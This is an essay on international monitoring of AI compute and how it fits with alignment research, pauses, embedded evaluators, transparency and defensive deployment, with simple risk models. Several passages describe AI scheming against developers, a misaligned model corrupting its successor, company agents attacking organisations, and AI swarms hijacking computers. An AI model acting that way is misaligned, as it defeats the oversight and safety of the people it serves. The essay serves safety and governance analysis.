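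China's top diplomat said in June that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to a CNBC report cited by Semafor. China also has its own means of pressure. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

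Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of the agreements announced so far involves counting chips, admitting inspectors to data centres or limiting AI training.

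## How monitoring works with the other ways of reducing the risk

A monitoring body can stop or delay a dangerous project, but it can't make an AI system safe. Karnofsky therefore recommends global monitoring alongside alignment research, threat assessment, avoiding races, selective information sharing and defensive deployment. These other measures provide much of what a monitoring body needs, but some compete with it for chips or require keeping information secret that it would want to see.

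### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intended. Karnofsky's examples include systems too limited to have dangerous ambitions, systems that check one another, and ways to read a model's internal workings. He doubts that commercial incentives will lead to enough of this work, because making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than ruling out hidden aims.

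Even if safety research succeeds and building a safe system takes only 10% more effort than building a dangerous one, Karnofsky would still find the situation nerve-racking, because so many developers could skip the extra work. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of skipping it, the chance that at least one did would be about 65%. If a monitoring body caught 80% of offenders, the chance that at least one went undetected would fall to about 18%.

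Alignment research also gives the monitoring body a standard to enforce. Karnofsky suggests requiring every system above a certain capability level to do as well on alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known techniques.

Monitoring gives alignment researchers more time, but the time is only useful if they have models worth studying. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, a strict limit at that time would have held back alignment research along with the rest of AI development. A limit today would have to allow models advanced enough for researchers to learn from but not advanced enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels are.

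Compute limits also affect safety researchers, who need chips for their experiments. A regulator could exempt safety work, but inspectors often can't distinguish it from work on capabilities. The regulator could partly solve this by reserving some computing time for projects that publish their results, so that outsiders could judge what the work was for.

### Threat assessment

Threat assessment means measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI systems are. It gives inspectors a reason to stop a project, and it can reduce the policing a regime needs. In Gan's example, a government that believed advancing alone carried more than a 34% risk of catastrophe had no reason to cheat. The evidence might also show that the danger is low, which Karnofsky would welcome because careful developers could then proceed more confidently.

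Good evidence is hard to get without the power to demand it. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR, where Cotra works, prepared a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to show that every question was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether any model reasoned in "neuralese" instead of English, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

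Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they liked before publication. For months, only a few people inside METR could see all the evidence and discuss it. When they could talk to more of their peers, considerations came up that they had missed.

A monitoring body with legal powers could ask open-ended questions and compare the answers with its records of how the chips had been used. It could also examine a model long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a misaligned model might corrupt its successor while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal those. Apollo evaluates AI systems and wants this kind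 of access, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it.

Threat assessment can also conflict with monitoring. Karnofsky suggests training some models to show dangerous behaviour, and a strict monitoring regime would have to license that training. An impressive demonstration of what AI can do might persuade one government to slow down and another to build the same thing faster.

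### Slowing down together

Karnofsky imagines two companies that would both prefer to move slowly but race because each fears the other. They could merge or agree to slow down, if antitrust law allowed it. But an agreement would be worth little unless each company could see that the other was keeping it.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes an arrangement in which developers stop certain work after a model fails a safety evaluation and resume only once they meet safety thresholds. It comes in four versions:

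1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. They agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
3. They hire the same auditor, and all of them pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The pauses of 2026 mostly resembled the voluntary version. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and in September announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies had good reason to stop after their agents had attacked other organisations, but outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' word that they had stopped. Even a data centre's electricity use might not reveal a pause, because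 the owner could use the idle chips to serve customers.

In his September essay, which links to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, Amodei tried to make such promises checkable. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

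Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If that happened, outsiders would see fewer releases while the race continued inside the companies.

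At the end of September, the White House turned some of these ideas into a voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems.

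The accord doesn't limit the pace of development or the amount of compute. It also creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Nobody can enforce it in court, and some important companies didn't join. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the meeting without signing. Still, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may give them some political cover for conversations that antitrust law makes risky.

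*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, though it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

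Amodei's strategy conflicts with avoiding races in another way. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic attracts staff through responsible practices and rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI policy blogger, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers even the "top" badly inadequate. Outside verification would make the strategy less risky, because a careful company wouldn't need to stay ahead to know what its rivals were doing.

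### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may then say what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

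This is a big improvement on the questionnaire that Cotra described, because the evaluators can ask staff directly and the company has much less control over what they publish. But the exception for architecture could matter, because whether a model reasons in neuralese depends on its architecture. METR might learn something worrying and have to leave out part of the evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive facts that the company can't share publicly. A compute monitoring body would need that information. Anthropic's arrangement with METR might show that a company can let outsiders see it without publishing it, but a rival company or government would still have to trust METR's conclusions.

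OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each group only the access it needs for a particular assessment. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, but a different run could be more dangerous and fall outside the agreement.

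Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

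| Step in 2026 | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Whether the company announced a pause or delayed a release | Whether training stopped, and what the chips did instead |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Who publicly supports the idea | Whether they have slowed down |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's findings and its comments on redactions | Architecture details and other redacted evidence |
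| Evaluators at OpenAI | Published findings on the agreed questions | Work outside the agreed scope |
| White House accord | Whether a company has named an auditor and a board committee | Whether its controls work, unless the auditor publishes |

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a step towards the single auditor described in *Coordinated Pausing*. But METR can only report what it finds. It can't make anyone slow down, and neither company has announced that it would pause if METR found a serious problem at the other.

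### Secrecy and total research transparency

Karnofsky recommends selective information sharing, telling everyone about ways to make AI safer but being more careful with information that helps people build AI. He would share some demonstrations of AI's power only with cautious developers and would keep model weights secret from everyone else.

Monitoring depends on security, because controls on chips do little to restrain someone who steals a finished model. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, along with restrictions on chips for China. Each inspector with access to a model's weights is another person who might leak them, so a monitoring body has to be at least as secure as the companies it inspects.

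Plan A proposes nearly the opposite, which it calls total research transparency. As Cotra describes it, anyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Customer data would stay private, and the weights would be secure even from the company's own researchers, who could use a model but not copy it.

Cotra thinks this would make rules radically simpler to write and enforce. Scientists could follow up surprises without justifying each question in advance, and competitors could object to a dangerous practice as soon as they saw it. A company would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies rely on.

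With total transparency, AI companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Cotra expects that governments will probably have to settle for a more limited regime based on outside auditing, which is METR's line of work. But she says that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI systems.

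Open research would also help any project hiding from inspectors. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a hidden project limited to year-old methods would need about three times as many chips as one that could read the latest research. Publishing everything would remove that handicap, but it would also let outsiders judge work that they can't understand from chip counts.

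Total transparency makes most sense when a regime already controls nearly all the chips, which is the aim of Plan A, because most of the people who could use the published methods would then be doing so where others could see. Without that control, transparency would mostly help developers who are behind to catch up, including the incautious ones. Selective sharing seems the better policy for now, though companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what outsiders can see.

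### Using safe AI for defence

Defensive deployment means using powerful AI to protect the world once its developers are confident that it is safe. Such AI could find and repair security holes before a misaligned system exploited them, and watch for signs that a misaligned system was already active. It could also compete with misaligned systems for money and allies, making it harder for them to gain influence.

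The same systems could help monitor AI development by comparing millions of chip sales with registry entries, or by reading records inside a sealed room so that a foreign inspector doesn't have to. Karnofsky also suggests offering useful AI products only to states that admit inspectors. That could work well for commercial software but badly for security patches, because a misaligned AI could use an excluded country's unpatched computers to attack everyone else.

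Defensive AI needs chips too, so if governments switched off most data centres, they would shut down many of the systems looking for security holes. A limit on training would leave those systems running, but their capabilities would stay the same while a hidden project's might improve. The defenders would have far more chips, and that might be enough if defence was about as easy as attack.

Developers might also call any new model defensive to avoid a limit, so an exception for defence should require the same safety case as any other use. Otherwise, the monitoring body might rely on a misaligned AI to find other misaligned AIs.

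### Karnofsky's three phases

Karnofsky divides the transition to powerful AI into three phases, which he illustrates with an imaginary company, Magma, that could build transformative AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to make its AI safe before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

In phase 1, nobody has a system that is both extremely powerful and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment and security, while Karnofsky's imagined international AI agency, the IAIA, watches for projects that might deploy a dangerous system. Monitoring mainly delays dangerous deployments, because no safe system is powerful enough to contain a dangerous one. The world is still in this phase at the end of 2026.

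Phase 2 begins when Magma has a powerful system that it can reasonably trust, while less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. The agency can now use AI to enforce its rules, and Magma can use its lead to strengthen the world's defences. If defence works well, the world can withstand a few dangerous projects that inspectors miss. But Karnofsky also considers a world in which dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe even if safe ones had several times as many resources. In that world, inspectors would have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment, and governments might need the drastic measures described earlier.

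In phase 3, the risk from misaligned AI is very low worldwide, and the main danger comes from people using obedient AI to seize power. The agency might then help governments reach a peaceful settlement. But its access to data centres and any shutdown codes it held would also be very valuable to someone trying to take over. Governments would need to decide well before phase 3 who could take those powers away from the agency.

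Karnofsky avoids calling alignment "solved" in phase 2, because each more capable system may need new safety methods. A monitoring body therefore shouldn't relax just because one company has built one safe system. It should also expect developers to announce phase 2 too early, since they could use the announcement to justify deploying their products.

When Karnofsky described these phases in 2022, he thought people should arguably already be working towards an agency like the IAIA, but not yet pushing for an actual regulator. He wanted ways to monitor projects and judge their danger, and people experienced in both. METR's work inside companies and the first verification prototypes are progress on those tasks. No international agency yet has the authority to use such methods.

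### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, would rely much less on restricting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that society should become more resilient, so that it can absorb harm from AI without a catastrophe. They doubt that governments could limit powerful AI to a few developers for long, because the knowledge to build it is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also worry that relying on a few developers would create single points of failure.

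Another approach puts defences where the harm would happen. A filter can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it, and repairing a security hole protects a computer from every attacker who would have exploited it. This is a strong argument for using such defences against misuse by small groups, which may need too few chips for inspectors to notice.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of controlling development. It recommends ways to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and repair the damage, but as a complement to restrictions on AI. Lennart Heim, one of the co-authors, also helped make the case for governing compute.

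The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time to build, and restrictions can provide some of that time. Monitoring only the largest projects could alert governments to a new capability years before small groups could train a model that has it, provided nobody stole or published the weights.

Some threats may leave much less time. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He estimated that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Better security would directly reduce that danger, whoever built the swarm, but many hospitals and water companies couldn't replace their old computer systems within a year.

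The disagreement is about whether society could recover from a serious AI accident. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually enough for people to learn from accidents, as they have with other technologies. That seems reasonable for fraud and most cyberattacks. But if a misaligned system defeated humanity, as Karnofsky thinks one might, people could not repair the damage afterwards.

### What could replace monitoring

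Monitoring matters most for a developer that ignores warnings, signs no agreement and hides its work. Alignment research doesn't restrain such a developer unless the developer chooses to use the results. Threat assessment might change its mind, but a company that expects huge profits may dismiss the evidence. Both can greatly improve monitoring but can't replace it.

Avoiding races could replace more of the monitoring if every developer near the frontier wanted to slow down, because evaluators inside a few companies might then be enough. Nobody would have to search the world for hidden chips until a less willing developer could catch up. Good security would help delay that by keeping the leaders' models and methods from followers.

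Defensive deployment and resilience are closer to substitutes for monitoring, because they work even if nobody finds the dangerous project. A hospital with secure computers has some protection against an AI system from a data centre that inspectors missed. For threats that society can survive and learn from, governments may well get more safety from strengthening defences than from trying to find the last few thousand chips.

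## When monitoring reduces the risk without removing it

To eliminate the danger, a monitoring regime would have to find even the last few thousand chips. Inspectors would have to see every dangerous project, judge it correctly and stop it in time, for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI. A regime that falls short can still prevent some catastrophes and delay others, but under some conditions it could leave the world worse off.

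### Why elimination is so hard

Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and spies can all miss a project, especially one that a government is hiding. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the plan, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and says an American project could probably divert a similar share. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's AI projects than the MAIM proposal for deterrence by sabotage acknowledges.

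Inspectors can also misjudge a project even when they see everything it does. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A gives an example in which an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems subtly smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. By the time American regulators have discussed this with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, a report suggests that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The critic doubts that regulators working like this could slow the improvement of AI methods by more than a factor of two.

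Even a monitoring regime that works well at every step lets some dangerous projects through. If inspectors see 95% of dangerous projects and recognize 95% of those as dangerous, and governments stop 95% of the ones recognized, about 14% of dangerous projects still go ahead.

The regime would then have to keep this up for a very long time. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, estimates that researchers might need decades before anyone could safely lift an international halt. The agenda favours such a halt but lists "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

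### Fewer catastrophes, or later ones

Mitigation can mean that fewer catastrophes happen, or that they happen later. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these are related.

Suppose that each year five incautious projects are capable of building a dangerous system, and that each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody interferes. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Now suppose that inspectors detect 80% of the projects and governments stop 90% of those. Together they stop 72%, which lowers each project's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 2.8%. With *n* projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

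1 − (1 − 0.028)^*n*,

which is about 13% for one year's five projects.

That is a big improvement, but the risk accumulates. With 25 projects over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 51%. If the number of capable projects doubles every year, the five-year total is 155 and the chance is about 99%.

| Years | No monitoring, five projects a year | Monitoring, five projects a year | Monitoring, projects double every year |
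|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 79% | 35% | 63% |
| 5 | 93% | 51% | 99% |
| 10 | more than 99% | 76% | almost 100% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 94% | almost 100% |

With five projects a year, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 16 months without monitoring and after almost five years with it. This delay permanently reduces the total risk only if something else ends the danger. Otherwise, a catastrophe is still nearly certain eventually. If, after five years, researchers found a reliable way to make such systems safe and every developer used it, monitoring would have cut the total risk from 93% to 51%.

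In the model, the regime would have to stop about 98% of the projects, instead of 72%, to keep the risk below 5% over five years, and about 99.8% to keep it below 5% over fifty years.

### When projects fail together

These calculations assume that projects succeed or fail independently, but developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. In an extreme case, all five projects each year rely on one method, which has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaw exists, any project that goes ahead causes a catastrophe, so the yearly risk without monitoring is 10% instead of 41%.

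Monitoring helps much less in this case because the regime has to stop all five projects whenever the method is flawed. Its chance of doing that is 0.72^5, or about 19%, so monitoring lowers the yearly risk only from 10% to about 8%. If developers share a flawed method, warning all of them could do far more good than catching them one at a time.

Inspectors can have a shared blind spot too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers have found a way to train powerful models on hardware nobody tracks. In that case, inspectors detect nothing for five years. Otherwise, they detect every project. The average detection rate is still 80%, and governments still stop 90% of the projects that inspectors detect. The five-year risk is now about 36%, lower than the 51% in the original model, because the missed detections are concentrated in the scenario where developers have found such a method.

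In that unlucky case, however, the risk is 93%, the same as without monitoring. Firmer enforcement can't bring the overall risk below about 19%, because governments can't stop projects they don't know about.

The risk is higher if the regime measured its 80% detection rate only on kinds of projects it already knew how to find. The possible blind spot then adds to the ordinary misses, bringing the five-year risk to about 59%. A regime that already has good sales records might therefore gain more from an unrelated source of information, such as whistleblowers, than from even better records.

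### What the regime needs

Monitoring works best while few organisations can build a dangerous system. If the number of capable projects doubled every year, the regime would have to raise the share it stopped from 72% in the first year to about 98% in the fifth to hold the yearly risk at 13%. MIRI's agenda warns that a coordinated pause gets harder as more actors become able to do frontier AI development. Plan A would deliberately increase the number of such actors. Forethought points out that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and methods for a very fast intelligence explosion.

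Inspectors also have to find a hidden project before it finishes, but they may have years to do so if it has few chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the research compute would go about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Suppose a leading company with 10% of the world's compute could complete an intelligence explosion in one year. If the same relationship held, a hidden project with 0.5% would take about ten years, with a range of 5 to 15 years.

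Open research would shorten that time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that if companies published almost all their research, covert projects could use about 38% of total AI progress. If researchers and auditors instead worked in long-term isolation, that share would drop to about 7%, but outsiders would learn almost nothing to help them judge whether the systems were safe.

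If a government openly broke the rules at its declared data centres, with their far larger number of chips, inspectors might have only days.

Forethought describes how enforcement could become harder if a third power reached the frontier. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within striking distance of the United States and others of China. The United States alone could no longer stop a European project. It would have to trust China to destroy the chips within China's reach, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

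The regime also has to keep lowering its compute thresholds as methods improve, or inspectors will miss more projects even if they apply the rules perfectly.

### What to do with the time

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the risk depends more on how much useful safety work is done during a delay than on how long the delay lasts, so ten years isn't necessarily better than five. AI systems could do much of this work if developers could safely make them capable enough. The timing of the delay matters too, as in Amodei's argument about the models of 2023. If a long slowdown had come before anyone invented the transformer, researchers would have had to throw away most of their findings.

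A slowdown also lets developers accept what the essay calls a safety tax, the efficiency lost by choosing a safer method. For example, developers could agree to use only models that reason in readable text, and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. In a race, a company that did this alone would fall behind.

The essay puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% after ten years of well-executed Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude compute limits with no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and a great future requires more than avoiding a catastrophe. The 95% also assumes that the world follows the path in the scenario. If half of all attempts at Plan A followed that path and the other half turned out no better than no slowdown, the average chance would be about 58%.

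The essay also warns that a slowdown can do net harm if it comes too early or governments run it badly, because it may use up political support and the leader's head start without making AI safer. The essay still holds that even a crude slowdown would probably be better than none.

Soon after Karnofsky published his scenario, Eli Lifland, who later helped write Plan A, and a co-author were more pessimistic about it. Lifland gave Magma, the scenario's careful company with a short head start, a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and his co-author 56%. Lifland thought Magma might create a period of low risk and extend it by up to a few years, but probably not by many.

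They also doubted that more effort would help much. Lifland estimated that doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would cut the risk by about 3% in relative terms, lowering his 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. His co-author expected a change of 0.4%. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the large gap between a good slowdown and a bad one in the Plan A essay, though ten years of work with millions of capable AI systems would be far more than a doubling of effort. The two forecasters disagreed widely even after analysing the same scenario together, so their numbers are weak evidence. But neither thought a careful company with a head start would be enough to make the world safe.

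Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that delay is also risky, because the longer the world waits for advanced AI, the longer it lives with other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. At some point, the risk from waiting another year would exceed the risk from going ahead. He thinks this reasoning would justify a delay of decades, but not centuries.

### If dangerous AI becomes cheap

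In his "vulnerable world" argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a situation in which ordinary monitoring would fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far, most of the balls have been beneficial, and some have been mixed or harmful. But one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

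In his best-known thought experiment, people discover an easy way to make nuclear weapons at home from common materials. Almost everyone might want to prevent their use, but with so many people able to build a bomb, a few would do it anyway.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. In particular, governments would have to become much better at stopping individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and at cooperating with one another.

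AI could be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, if dangerous systems became cheap to build. Suppose 10,000 groups could each build one, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If a monitoring regime stopped 99% of the groups, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would still be about 10%. If a million groups could build one, a catastrophe within a year would be almost certain, even if the regime still stopped 99% of them.

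Plan A's deal also depends on dangerous AI staying expensive to train. According to Astral Codex Ten, once someone can train dangerous AI on university-grade hardware, agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible, because anybody could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

People disagree about how soon that might happen. One participant in the discussion of Plan A expects researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. The first participant would limit what researchers can publish and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another objects that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient method, and each could use it without the other knowing.

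Chip records would be of little use in such a world, so governments would have to watch people instead. Bostrom considers near-total surveillance as one possible response, which would create opportunities for abuse.

Monitoring the largest developers could still give governments some years to build defences before a dangerous capability became cheap. In its agenda, MIRI is pessimistic about defence because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If MIRI is right, governments would have to make use of the extra years by roughly the time dangerous AI becomes cheap.

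### When a deal ends

The Plan A deal may not last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one Plan A author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year and 75% over twenty years.

The essay estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. A passage from the plan, quoted by a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, puts the chance below 10% in one scenario. According to the essay, a breakdown of the deal is the bigger and more neglected danger, though its outcomes would be slightly better than those of a successful covert project.

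If the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research, but an international consortium would ban the use of any method it judged too dangerous. Unused methods would therefore accumulate along with the chips. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods almost at once, on far more chips than it had before.

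The earlier estimate that this could compress a year-long intelligence explosion into less than a day is probably too extreme. A commenter on Forethought's essay points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. More chips won't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. An explosion after a collapse could still be much faster than one today.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a deal has a 50% chance of collapsing:

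| | Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if it collapses | Average risk with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 80% | 10% | 95% | 53% |
| Low danger | 10% | 2% | 30% | 16% |

The deal is clearly worth signing in the high-danger case, but in the low-danger case it increases the risk. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous therefore has a good reason to insist on a plan for what happens if the deal ends.

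Plan A proposes the mutual destruction of chips described earlier, but governments might not go through with it. Forethought therefore leans towards limiting chip production from the start and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Governments could build more chips later if they needed them, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable existing data centres.

Forethought's approach has two large drawbacks. Better methods are more likely than chips to leak to hidden projects, and the most efficient methods may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, wants someone to work out a version that mainly limits compute, and thinks this version might also be easier to enforce.

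The critic who invented the Indian example would go further and dismantle much of the chip industry, including its factories and their equipment. If the deal then collapsed, the critic expects countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. A defender of Plan A replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater threat if nobody else had many. The critic answered that chips probably wear out after about five years and that spies would probably discover the project. Both points are plausible, but a regime that relied on them would fail if the project finished before its chips wore out or spies found it.

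### Secrecy and less careful developers

Monitoring might also lead developers to hide their work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that, even without monitoring, companies might want to keep an AI project secret if automated research could produce extremely powerful AI within a few months. A regime that threatened to stop them would give them another reason for secrecy.

Monitoring could increase the danger even if inspectors caught most secret projects. Suppose a declared project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The regime's rules are so strict that the project closes, and its staff move to a secret project with worse safeguards and a 20% chance of causing one. If the regime stops 72% of secret projects, the remaining risk is 5.6%, slightly more than before. The risk could also rise if the work moved to a careless developer in a country outside the agreement.

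But secrecy is difficult and expensive. Staff, electricity use or foreign spies could give the project away. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that hiding would cut developers off from customers, and that they might need this contact to train powerful models. A project that moved abroad would still need chips from the same few suppliers.

So the danger is greatest if the regime is strict with declared projects but lax about chip supplies. A regime could reduce the danger by letting cooperative developers do much useful work under inspection, which would give them less reason to leave. This wouldn't deter a government that wanted to cheat. The commenter who quoted Plan A on covert projects argues that China might run one even if it expected to fail, because signing the deal would still slow the United States. But if China were caught, it could lose the deal and face an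 American programme running at full speed again.

### False confidence

A government that trusts its inspectors too much may neglect other precautions. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification isn't really "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. Inspections also can't give a country a reason to stay in the deal once its leadership or the balance of power changes.

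Monitoring that covers nearly all compute can still miss a large amount of it. Friedman notes that Plan A seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. If the world had the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the remaining 1% would equal a million H100s, ten times as many chips as in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip data centre.

If inspectors find no violations in a year, the monitoring regime may have deterred everyone, or it may have missed violations it can't detect. Officials who assume it deterred everyone might cut spending on security and alignment research when they need it most.

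In the original model, false confidence would cancel the benefit of monitoring only if it made people so careless that each project's chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 10% to about 36%. Smaller lapses would reduce the benefit without eliminating it. In the blind-spot case, though, any extra carelessness would make things worse, because monitoring would provide no protection to offset it.

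Governments could also test the regime by each secretly setting up a few harmless sites that looked like covert AI projects and counting how many the inspectors found. If the inspectors found 16 out of 20, officials would know that the regime was missing perhaps a fifth of such sites, and they could plan their other defences accordingly. But the test would only cover the kinds of hidden projects that somebody had thought of.
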